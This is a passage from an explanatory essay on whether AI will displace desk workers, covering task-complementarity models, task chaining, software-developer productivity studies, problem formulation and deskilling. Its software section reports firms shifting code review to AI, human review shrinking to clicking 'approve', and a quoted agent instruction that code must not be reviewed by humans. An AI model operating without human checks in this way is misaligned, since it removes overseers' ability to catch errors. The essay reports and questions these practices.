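0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Output has risen by 60 percent even though the machine is worse at the task than the person it replaced. In this example, any machine more than half as good as the worker would raise output. The worker has also become harder to replace, because giving the second task to a machine as good as the first would cut output to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when a firm automates part of a job, and that exposure scores overstate displacement wherever tasks depend on each other in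 this way.

How much this protects workers depends on what the extra time achieves. In the model, quality rises in proportion to time, which seems generous. A lawyer who spends eight hours on a strategy instead of four will rarely produce one that is twice as good. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the machine has to be at least 71 percent as good as the worker, rather than 50 percent, before output improves. Customers must also want the better quality. Clients may not pay for a more thoughtful version of a standard will. The firm can then use the freed time to serve more clients or to employ fewer lawyers, so elasticity matters again.

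The protection can also end suddenly. aleximas and a co-author imagine a firm that can automate a task for $10 million. If nineteen other human tasks remain, the firm still needs the worker and the investment may not pay. If it is the only task left, the same $10 million saves the whole salary. This makes jobs with few tasks riskier than their exposure suggests, and they worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants. Among desk jobs, data entry is an obvious candidate for this risk. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that workers in jobs with many tasks may become more and more valuable until AI can do the last one, and then lose the job almost overnight.

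### When firms hand over a whole run of steps

In the O-ring model, the tasks that people keep become more valuable. By contrast, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a firm can save money by giving AI a task that a person does better.

They start from the premise that somebody has to check AI's work, which takes time. They describe a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Whether AI writes only the draft or also finds the data and runs the analysis in one go, the data scientist checks only the draft. The longer chain is more likely to go wrong, but each human step in the middle would require another check or some manual work.

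One example has three steps, with numbers given in units of a worker's time. When AI does a step, the worker checks the result and has AI try again until it succeeds, so the worker's expected time on that step is the time for one check divided by AI's chance of success on each try.

| Step | Person does it | AI does it and a person checks | Cheaper on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 ÷ 0.95 = 26.3 | Person |
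| 2 | 6 | 3.5 ÷ 0.3 = 11.7 | Person |
| 3 | 8 | 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 | AI |

Taking the cheaper option for each step costs 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the end result, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26 percent. The worker then needs about 3.9 checks on average, at 4 units each, for a total of 15.6. AI is bad at the second step, so chaining only the second and third steps would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately. The firm gives AI the second step only because it comes between the other two, and most of the saving comes from the expensive first step.

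The example holds only if the worker can recognise a bad result at the end, and do so at least as quickly as if AI had done only the last step. This is realistic for a program that either runs or crashes, but much less so for a legal opinion, where a well-written final text may show no trace of a precedent that AI missed during research. Firms have a good reason to keep a person involved in the intermediate steps when hidden errors are expensive.

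The order of the tasks also matters in this model. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background reading, slides and examples in one block beforehand, so AI can prepare all of it and the lecturer can check it once. A tutor needs much the same material but uses it between questions to a student, which makes the work harder to hand over to AI. The two jobs could have similar exposure scores but very different amounts of automation.

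Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining the Eloundou scores with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. The tasks that AI does tend to be next to each other in the workflow. AI is more likely to do a given kind of task in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones, and it does fewer of the exposed tasks when they are scattered. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model put them in order, but they found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, because neighbouring tasks often use the same files and software, and a company that has connected AI to these for one task can easily use it for the next.

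The difficulty of switching between people and AI can also protect human work. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. The model handled routine questions well, but people were still better at noticing what a customer left unsaid and at preventing a public row. A manager explained that separating the delicate moments from the routine would mean too many switches within a conversation. Firms therefore have a reason to give a whole stretch of work to either people or AI. For now, people may keep routine tasks that AI could do. Once AI becomes tolerable at the delicate parts, firms may give it those too, including some that people still do better.

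### Redrawing the job

Employers can also change which tasks belong to which job. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) describes a trade-off in doing so. A worker's pay depends on the most expert task in the job, so an employer who has a senior lawyer do the filing pays a senior lawyer's wage for it. But if someone else does the filing, that person has to work out what the lawyer has already done.

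AI can change how work is divided among people. If a machine takes standard inputs and gives standard outputs, anyone can pick up the work where the machine leaves off, so the employer can split the job. If running the machine well requires knowing the case, the person who knows the case tends to take on more of the surrounding tasks. AI can also change jobs without automating any of their existing tasks. For example, a good automatic summary of a file makes it easier to pass the file to a colleague.

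Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors. When AI starts reading scans, the hospital may combine advising doctors and supervising the AI in one broad job. Or it may split the work between a senior doctor who only advises and a newly hired specialist who supervises the AI. The exposure score based on the old task list is the same in both cases, but the hospital needs different people.

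Rules meant to protect a profession can save the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one below it. Gans shows that this can happen when a rule keeps a bundle of tasks together. If only a lawyer may sign off on document review, for instance, a law firm may have the lawyer run the AI and stop employing the paralegals who used to do the reviewing. Counting only lawyers would then miss the lost paralegal jobs.

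### What happened in software

Software is the best place to test these ideas, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly all their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

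Commits, which are saved bundles of changes to the code, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line as the developer types. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, reports that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the agents that work on their own. The fairer comparison is therefore between 140 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases, which is still a large gap.

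Demirer and colleagues blame the human stages that come after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity, which is distinct from the elasticity of demand, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. In the simplest case, with a single stage that gives the two inputs equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 percent if human effort stayed the same. This supports the O-ring model's idea that the remaining human tasks limit total output.

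They also found little sign that users wanted much more software. The number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any. This is weak evidence about the elasticity of demand, because many apps were already free or nearly free, so cheaper programming couldn't lower their price much. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, which many programmers work on.

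A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have become part of the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute a smaller increase, of about 46 percent, to AI. The pull requests also became larger, so developers hadn't just split the same work into more pieces.

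Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the O-ring model predicts, and each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. But the company soon eased the bottleneck by shifting reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, so much of the remaining human review was just clicking "approve". This looks more like chaining, in which AI writes the change and checks it, and a person glances at the result.

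He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. That is reassuring, but the measure is coarse and wouldn't catch code that works today but is hard to maintain. Software companies disagree about how much human oversight to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while other developers insist that a person must remain accountable for every change.

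The same records contain a hint about employment. Total pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer grew 2.1-fold, which implies that the number of people contributing code rose by about half. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely written code before, and a growing company might have hired even more people without AI. Still, at least over these ten months, the company used its large productivity gain to build more rather than to get by with fewer programmers.

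### When the last tenth fills the day

Amodei's optimistic case was that people whose job is 90 percent automated will expand the other 10 percent until it fills their time. If a firm has 100 lawyers in that position, the remaining work would keep only 10 of them busy at the old volume of business, so that work has to grow tenfold to keep them all. If the firm takes three times as many cases and spends twice as long on the human part of each, it needs 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 lawyers. New tasks, such as supervising the AI, would have to occupy the other 40.

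Tripling the number of cases requires clients who were previously put off by the price. Spending twice as long on each case requires clients who will pay for the improvement. A lawyer negotiating a large merger can probably find them, because a slightly better deal may be worth millions. Someone who types invoices into a database can't, because a correctly typed invoice doesn't get better with more attention. Nearly all the growth in that job would have to come from more invoices, and companies don't receive more invoices because typing them is cheaper.

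The remaining tenth must also stay with the lawyers. If it consists of short interventions in work that AI otherwise does alone, the firm has a reason to let AI do those too once it makes few enough mistakes. AI is less likely to take over long conversations with clients at the start or end of a case, or steps where a mistake would be serious and hard to spot later. Even then, the firm could move the human part to another occupation, as when a hospital has a specialist supervise its AI instead of a radiologist.

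The optimistic case is harder to make for the short run, because hiring can fall faster than demand grows. A firm can stop recruiting this month, but new clients have to learn that the service has become cheaper and find a use for it. Even if demand grew tenfold over twenty years, many lawyers could be out of work in the first five, the period Amodei's forecast covers.

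## The argument that people are still needed to formulate problems

Whether the last tenth of a job can keep people employed depends on what that tenth is. Many people think it will be deciding which problems AI should work on. If they are right, the third premise of the argument for mass unemployment fails, because part of the work will still need people and will become more valuable as AI improves.

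Problem formulation means deciding which problem to work on, what counts as solving it and what constraints apply. Suppose the manager of an online clothes shop tells an AI agent to reduce returns. The agent could write more accurate descriptions of the clothes, hide the returns form, or block the customers who send the most back. All three would reduce returns, but the manager wants only the first. Someone has to recognise that the shop's problem is clothes that disappoint people, and that driving customers away doesn't count as solving it.

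### Why cheap execution could make good questions more valuable

The Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2026), in *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, divides almost every valuable task into three phases: asking the right question, carrying out the steps, and evaluating the result. For most of history people had to do all three, but AI is now becoming very good at the second. In standard economics, when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap flights raised the demand for hotel rooms near beaches. He therefore argues that making it cheaper to carry out the steps should raise the value of good questions and careful evaluation. He expects many workers to become "Chief Question Officers", who know what to ask AI for, why it matters and how to tell whether it has succeeded.

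This argument doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. A client going through a divorce may care most about keeping the house, or about ending the quarrel quickly. That information starts in the client's head, and the client has often never put it into words, so someone has to draw it out.

Cheap execution also makes more questions worth asking. A hospital that would need three months of an analyst's time to find out why patients miss appointments may never look into it. If the answer costs $50, the hospital can afford to investigate that and twenty other questions. Demand for people who formulate problems could therefore rise because each good question is worth more and because more questions are worth pursuing.

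The idea that formulating a problem can matter more than solving it predates computers. In 1938 Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that the formulation of a problem is "often more essential than its solution", which may take only mathematical or experimental skill. Their example was Galileo, who formulated the problem of measuring the speed of light but did not solve it.

The psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels quoted the remark in 1971 and tried to measure the ability. They had art students choose objects from a collection, arrange them into a still life and draw it. Students who handled more of the objects and examined them more closely before drawing produced work that art experts rated as more original. This suggests that people differ in how well they find problems and that the difference affects the result, but it doesn't show whether a machine could find problems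 too.

### What judgment is worth when tools improve

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model this idea in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. In their model, a designer improves a product in rounds. In each round, the designer spots something worth improving with probability g, and the improvement brings a gain of M after subtracting the cost of the work. The process ends the first time the designer spots nothing.

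Let V be the expected value of the whole process. With probability g the designer gains M and is then back at the start, with a process still worth V. So

V = g(M + V), which gives V = gM / (1 − g).

| Chance of spotting the next improvement (g) | Value if each improvement gains 1 | Value if each improvement gains 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 |

A better tool raises M, because it makes each improvement easier or more effective. Doubling M adds 1 to the value of the first designer's work and 9 to the second's. Agrawal and colleagues call g opportunity judgment. In their model, a higher g always makes a tool more valuable, while greater skill at carrying out the improvement makes it less valuable, because the tool replaces that skill.

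They distinguish this from payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do once the facts are clear. Their example is a doctor who uses AI to diagnose patients. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 to a patient and a wrong one does harm worth 50. AI that raises diagnostic accuracy from 70 to 90 percent raises the expected value of a treatment from 55 to 85, a gain of 30. But a diagnosis helps only if the doctor knows how to act on it. The average gain per patient is 24 if the doctor knows a treatment for 80 percent of diagnoses, and only 6 if the doctor knows one for 20 percent.

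Payoff judgment doesn't always make a tool more valuable, because people tend to put in less effort when they have a tool to help them. If a doctor relies on the AI so heavily that the final diagnosis becomes less accurate, good payoff judgment makes the loss larger. Formulating a problem takes both kinds of judgment, since people have to notice that something is worth working on and know which outcomes would be good.

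There is little direct evidence on how AI affects skill in execution or judgment. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment in which the economist Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects execution and the other qualities reflect judgment. That is plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

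A more serious limitation of the model for this argument is that Agrawal and colleagues assume g is the same with and without the tool, though they acknowledge in a footnote that a tool might improve opportunity judgment directly. So they show how much judgment is worth if people have to supply it, but not whether AI will supply it instead.

If anything, their formula shows why AI companies would want to try. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the value from 9 to 19, slightly more than doubling M would. If an AI could spot improvements with a probability of 0.9 for anyone who asked, the first designer would catch up with the second, whose talent would no longer be scarce.

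### People who know more than the AI

In a different model, some people have a more secure role. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe an economy in which people can solve problems up to their own level of knowledge and must ask for help with harder ones, which takes up the helper's time. Firms therefore have less knowledgeable people do the routine work and keep the most knowledgeable free for the exceptions. In a law firm, for example, associates handle ordinary cases and bring the hard ones to partners.

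AI then adds a large supply of agents that all have the same level of knowledge. If they can work on their own at the level of an associate, the best partners switch to supporting the AI's work, and the best associates move up into partners' roles. People shift from routine work to solving hard problems, much as Brynjolfsson expects. But if the AI is as good as a partner, the least knowledgeable partners move down into routine work. The theory therefore predicts that AI will move people into problem solving or out of it, depending on how good the AI is.

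In the model described in IESE Business School's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024), people who know more than the AI are never redundant, because they can specialise in problems it can't solve. Whether everyone else has work depends on computing power. While there is too little for AI to do everything useful, they still have routine work, perhaps with an AI to help them. If computing power becomes abundant enough, they may have no work.

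The most knowledgeable workers become less secure each time AI improves. If an AI knew more than 90 percent of lawyers, the other 10 percent would be safe only until the next model came out. But Ide and Talamàs rank everyone on a single scale of knowledge, which is probably too pessimistic about people. A family lawyer may know less law than the AI and still know that a particular client will regret selling the house.

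In this model, problems also turn up without anyone having to find them. The people who keep working are those who can solve the hardest problems, and they may not be the ones who are good at choosing what to work on. The model therefore supports the claim that experts will have work while they stay ahead of AI, but offers little support for the claim that people will stay employed because they formulate problems.

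Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable people tend to benefit most when technical limits or regulation allow AI only to advise, because AI then helps them with hard problems without competing for their routine work. However, total output is lower than when firms can let AI act alone.

### Checking as the scarce part

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI agents which plan and learn for themselves increasingly take over the judgment that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people. They expect the scarce human input to be verification, which means checking that AI did the right thing and taking responsibility for the result.

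Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show. Anyone can judge a picture or a short chat answer within seconds, which they think is why these uses of AI spread first. A pension plan is harder to judge because its flaws may take decades to appear. They expect firms to organise work like a sandwich, in which people state what they want, machines do it, and people check the result and answer for it.

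In mathematics, AI's work needs checking, but some of the checking can be automated. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes mathematical results that OpenAI released from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs, however, came with formal versions, which a computer program can check line by line. When people can state a problem exactly, machines can do much of the verification. But the program can't determine whether the statement it checked is the one people cared about, and settling that is part of formulating the problem.

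A shortage of human checkers doesn't guarantee jobs for them either. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. That is a good reason for firms to employ human checkers, but Catalini and colleagues still expect firms to deploy AI without proper checks, since the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. The software company that He and colleagues studied eased its reviewing bottleneck largely by handing reviews to AI.

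The checker also has to catch mistakes that the AI would miss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experimental evidence and suggests that putting people and AI together often gives worse results than the better of the two alone. Much of that evidence comes from older and simpler AI systems. Still, employers will eventually notice if a checker overrules correct answers as often as wrong ones, because that adds cost without adding safety.

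### AI can pose questions too

If AI learns to formulate problems well, the value of good questions won't protect the jobs of the people who ask them. Research is a useful field for testing whether AI can do this, because researchers put a lot of effort into choosing questions and later find out whether they chose well.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for research on language processing, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI agent. The study randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed each paper without knowing whether a person or the AI had written the idea. The table compares their scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers had given the ideas before anyone carried them out.

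| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score before the work | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall score after the work | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Expected effectiveness before the work | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness after the work | 4.78 | 4.13 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals, but their scores fell significantly more once carried out. The human ideas finished ahead, though with so few projects that lead could be due to chance. When Si and colleagues compared the average score of each idea, the final difference was not statistically significant.

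The AI agent in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) had no trouble producing ideas. It started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. It seems to have had difficulty telling which ideas would work, but the human reviewers weren't much good at this either. In most cases, their scores before the work were only weakly related to the scores after it. This weakens the argument that people will keep their jobs because they are better at judging which questions to pursue.

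The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is far behind today's best. Most of the newer evidence comes from AI companies' studies of their own researchers. It covers one unusual occupation, and the companies have an interest in how the results look.

Some of this evidence is about execution alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, so someone else has already chosen the question. AI systems went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to nearly exhausting the benchmark fifteen months later.

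Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing whether AI can formulate problems. It examined whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's result at 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, but describes these as the times Claude "matched" the researcher's judgment, so it is unclear whether Claude's choices were better or merely the same. Choosing the next step in a project is a smaller decision than choosing the project, but research consists largely of such steps, and Claude quickly got better at choosing them.

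*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that in September 2026, OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the company's agents produced. That share isn't a very good measure, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. A more informative finding is that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

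OpenAI's November figures, as The Rundown AI reports them, show that agents finished a growing share of the tasks researchers delegated to them without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The results depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

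These percentages provide very little evidence about whether AI can formulate problems, because a person chose every task, yet they are often taken as a sign of how soon AI will replace researchers. Even a success rate of 100 percent would not show whether the agents could have chosen the tasks themselves. Part of the improvement may also come from researchers getting better at deciding what to delegate, which is itself a human skill at formulating problems.

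In OpenAI's interviews with its staff, researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. OpenAI is working to end that advantage. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* describes the company's goal for March 2028 as an automated researcher that can generate research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

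Anthropic's measure of its own work also suggests that people are leaving more of the decisions to AI. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The broader the prompt, the more Claude has to decide which smaller problems to solve. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

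Defenders of the argument can reply that AI research is an unusually easy field for AI to learn to ask questions in, because its literature is online and an experiment often gives a clear number within days. In most offices, a good formulation depends on things nobody has written down, such as why two departments don't trust each other or what a client is too embarrassed to mention. This gives people who work there an advantage, though an AI that sits in on the meetings and can question everyone involved would reduce it. The evidence supports the claim that people are still better than AI at choosing problems, but not the assumption that they will remain so for the five years of Amodei's forecast.

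### How many people it takes

Even if people remain better than AI at formulating problems, employers may need only a few of them to do it. Suppose a consultancy has 20 analysts who each spend one day a week deciding what to investigate and four days investigating it. If AI does the investigating, four analysts working full time could formulate as many problems as all 20 did before.

The firm would also want to keep its four best analysts. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, doubling M widens the gap between the two designers from 8 to 16, so better tools make good judgment more valuable relative to mediocre judgment. Before AI, the consultancy couldn't give every project to its best analyst, because that person didn't have time to investigate them all. With AI doing the investigating, the best analyst can take on many more projects, and the firm has less reason to keep colleagues who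 are only decent at asking questions. Human judgment can therefore become more valuable even as fewer people earn a living from it.

OpenAI's researchers already direct a lot of work done by AI agents. In October, their agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Running time is a poor measure of useful output, but the researchers evidently value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical and people might answer differently if real colleagues were at stake.

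Brynjolfsson answers that there will be far more problems to work on. He predicts that by 2050 most people will each direct more AI agents than today's biggest multinationals have employees, and that cheap experiments will lead to a burst of new products and businesses. Each new business would need someone to decide what it is for. The best analysts also can't formulate every business's problems, because doing so takes local knowledge. Someone who asks excellent questions about a bank's loans may have nothing useful to ask about a dental practice.

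Both points have some merit, but they depend on demand growing, as it must for the lawyers who have to expand the last tenth of their work. A consultancy's clients would have to want five times as many investigations, and have the time to read and act on them. A company with 20 good answers about its customers may not want another 80. Brynjolfsson also treats the good outcome as a choice. He warns that firms may use AI just to imitate and replace people, and that a handful of firms or governments could use it to centralise control.

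The data don't yet settle this question. Margondai and colleagues conclude that human work shifts towards specifying and checking in experiments, but that this shift barely appears in labour-market data. The weak labour-market evidence gives little support to Brynjolfsson's prediction, but it is also what one would expect if most firms had only begun to reorganise.

This objection seems the most damaging to the argument because, if it is correct, there will be fewer jobs even if people are better than AI at posing problems.

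### Learning to ask by doing the work

People usually learn to pose good problems by working on bad ones. A junior analyst who spends a week on a question before finding that the data can't answer it will ask a better one next time. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the Missing Junior Loop. Firms that automate entry-level tasks save money now, but they will have fewer people able to direct or check AI later, because expertise builds up through routine work.

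The research experiment gives this some indirect support. Experts rated the AI's ideas highly until someone carried them out, which suggests that a question's weaknesses are hard to see from the proposal alone. A person who has run many failed experiments may be better at seeing them.

Catalini and colleagues think experienced staff face a related trap, which they call the Codifier's Curse. To make AI more useful, experts write down what they know and correct its mistakes, and the firm can use those records to train their replacements. This could apply to formulating problems as much as to solving them. Every time a lawyer rewrites an AI's plan for a case because it misses what the client wants, the firm gains another example of how to frame a case.

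However, AI may also speed up learning. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect practice with AI simulations to help people discover their talents and reach mastery sooner. A researcher who used to wait a month for one result may now see ten in that time, and so find out ten times sooner which questions aren't worth pursuing. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had more computing power. People may learn less from results that AI produced for them, depending on how much of their skill comes from doing the work themselves.

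Unlike the other objections, this one points towards a shortage of capable people. The shortage would develop over years, because today's experienced analysts would still know how to formulate problems after firms stopped hiring juniors. Those who could still do so might then be very well paid. But the shortage wouldn't help graduates who can't get a first job, and it would give firms that can't find experienced people another reason to let AI choose the problems.

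### What people want to keep deciding

"People are needed to formulate problems" can mean that AI is unable to choose good problems, or that people don't want it to choose. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic that shows the difference. Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Nothing suggests that Claude was unable to deploy the repair itself, and the engineer's role was to authorise it.

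OpenAI likewise says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. It wants the pace of automated research to depend on whether humans can keep control and on democratic choices about the risks. Brynjolfsson predicts at the end of his essay that by 2050 the most important question about AI will be who gets to decide what it does.

A better model can overturn the claim about ability within months, but the claim about authority depends on what owners, voters and courts will accept. A patient may want to choose between a longer life and less pain, even if an AI could predict the choice correctly, and may want to discuss it with a doctor who will be responsible for what follows. Such preferences could protect some human work for a long time.

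Keeping decisions in human hands would protect fewer jobs than one might hope, because most desk workers have little authority. A payroll clerk or claims handler works on problems that managers and owners set, and a board can choose goals for a thousand AI agents without hiring anyone. Many jobs would be preserved only where each case needs its own human decision-maker, as each criminal trial needs a judge.

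## Whether AI raises or lowers the skill that jobs require

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman argued that employers take the planning out of workers' jobs and leave them only to carry out the work. A payroll clerk who only works on problems that managers set is in a similar position. If AI does this to desk work, the remaining jobs will require less expertise. This is a separate question from whether people lose their own abilities or never develop them.

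### Planning and doing

A craftsman works out how to do a job and then does it. Braverman traced the separation of these two tasks to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who promoted "scientific management" around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to study how workers did a job, turn their methods into rules, and give each worker detailed instructions at least a day ahead. He admitted that bricklayers had probably thought of all the best methods over 4,000 years. But he didn't expect workers to adopt a method that would put seven out of eight of them out of work, so he wanted managers to control the knowledge.

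Taylor also wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines, because they were cheaper. Braverman concluded that separating planning from doing gave employers both control and cheap labour. This separation also created a new kind of office work, the estimating, scheduling and record-keeping that had moved out of the workshop. Braverman expected managers to divide office work in the same way.

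In his defence, Taylor argued that an intelligent labourer could now do much of what a machinist used to do and earn better wages, while the machinist could move up to a better job, perhaps as a foreman. He said that people who felt sorry for the machinist were overlooking what the labourer gained.

Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticised Braverman's thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. The main empirical problem is that the loss of many crafts doesn't show that skill fell overall. Industrialisation also created skilled jobs, and American census data for the twentieth century show little change in the overall mix of skills. Studies that measured skill more directly mostly found a modest rise. Braverman knew that the growth of technical and administrative staff complicated his thesis, and Carter, in *Defending Marx and Braverman*, notes that Braverman's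 analysis covers how labour moves between occupations as well as what happens inside them. Braverman may well have been right that machinists lost skill but wrong that the workforce as a whole did.

The best-known case of automation widening a job comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Crowston and Bolici recount in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems* that after a paper mill automated its production, front-line operators were no longer limited to controlling single functions. Their jobs required more skill, and they began to do some of the managers' work. But Zuboff also warned that a computer system contains assumptions about how to do the work, so formal rules can replace a worker's discretion. The same technology can widen or narrow a job, depending partly on what managers want from it.

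### Computers and educated workers

Economists came to a more optimistic view of skill than Braverman's, at least for graduates. From about 1980, the pay gap between American graduates and other workers widened even though the number of graduates kept growing. A larger supply should have narrowed the gap, so demand for graduates must have grown faster than supply. Many economists attributed much of that growth in demand to computers, which took over routine tasks and helped professionals, and called the pattern skill-biased technical change.

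Employment shrank in occupations that consisted largely of routine tasks, as expected, but pay in those occupations didn't consistently fall, and in some it rose sharply. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer an explanation that is also relevant to AI. They argue that pay depends less on how many tasks a machine takes over than on whether those were the job's easy tasks or its hard ones.

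### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The argument starts with a ranking of tasks by the expertise they require, meaning training or know-how that most adults don't have. As in the model of Ide and Talamàs, people can do any task up to their own level of expertise and none above it. Each worker has to do all the tasks in the job that machines don't, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can take the job.

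If a machine takes over a job's expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, and their competition pushes pay down while employment rises. If the machine takes over the easy tasks instead, workers spend their time on the hard ones. Their pay rises because they are more productive and their expertise is scarce, but employment falls because fewer people are suited to the changed job. All these changes are relative to other occupations.

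Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk who did a lot of routine work in 1980. Pay figures are adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers mainly took over | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder tasks, such as computing prices |
| What was left | Solving problems in the accounts | Counting, stocking and weighing |
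| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 to 1.11 million (down 32%) | 0.54 to 1.48 million (up 175%) |
| Hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) |

An exposure score based on routine tasks would have treated these jobs much alike.

To test the idea more widely, they compared the US government's job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations that cover nearly all civilian employment. They measured expertise by vocabulary, counting a word as expert if it is rare and used mostly in one field. "Elasticity" counts because it usually signals economics, but "pernicious", though also rare, doesn't because it appears in law, medicine, journalism and other fields. They then used software that compares the meaning of sentences to identify which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. Proofreaders, for instance, no longer had to place the proof and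 the copy side by side on a reading board, and the average expertise of their tasks rose.

When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, compared with other occupations. But an occupation whose list of tasks grew by 10 percent tended to gain about 3 percent in pay and about 14 percent in employment.

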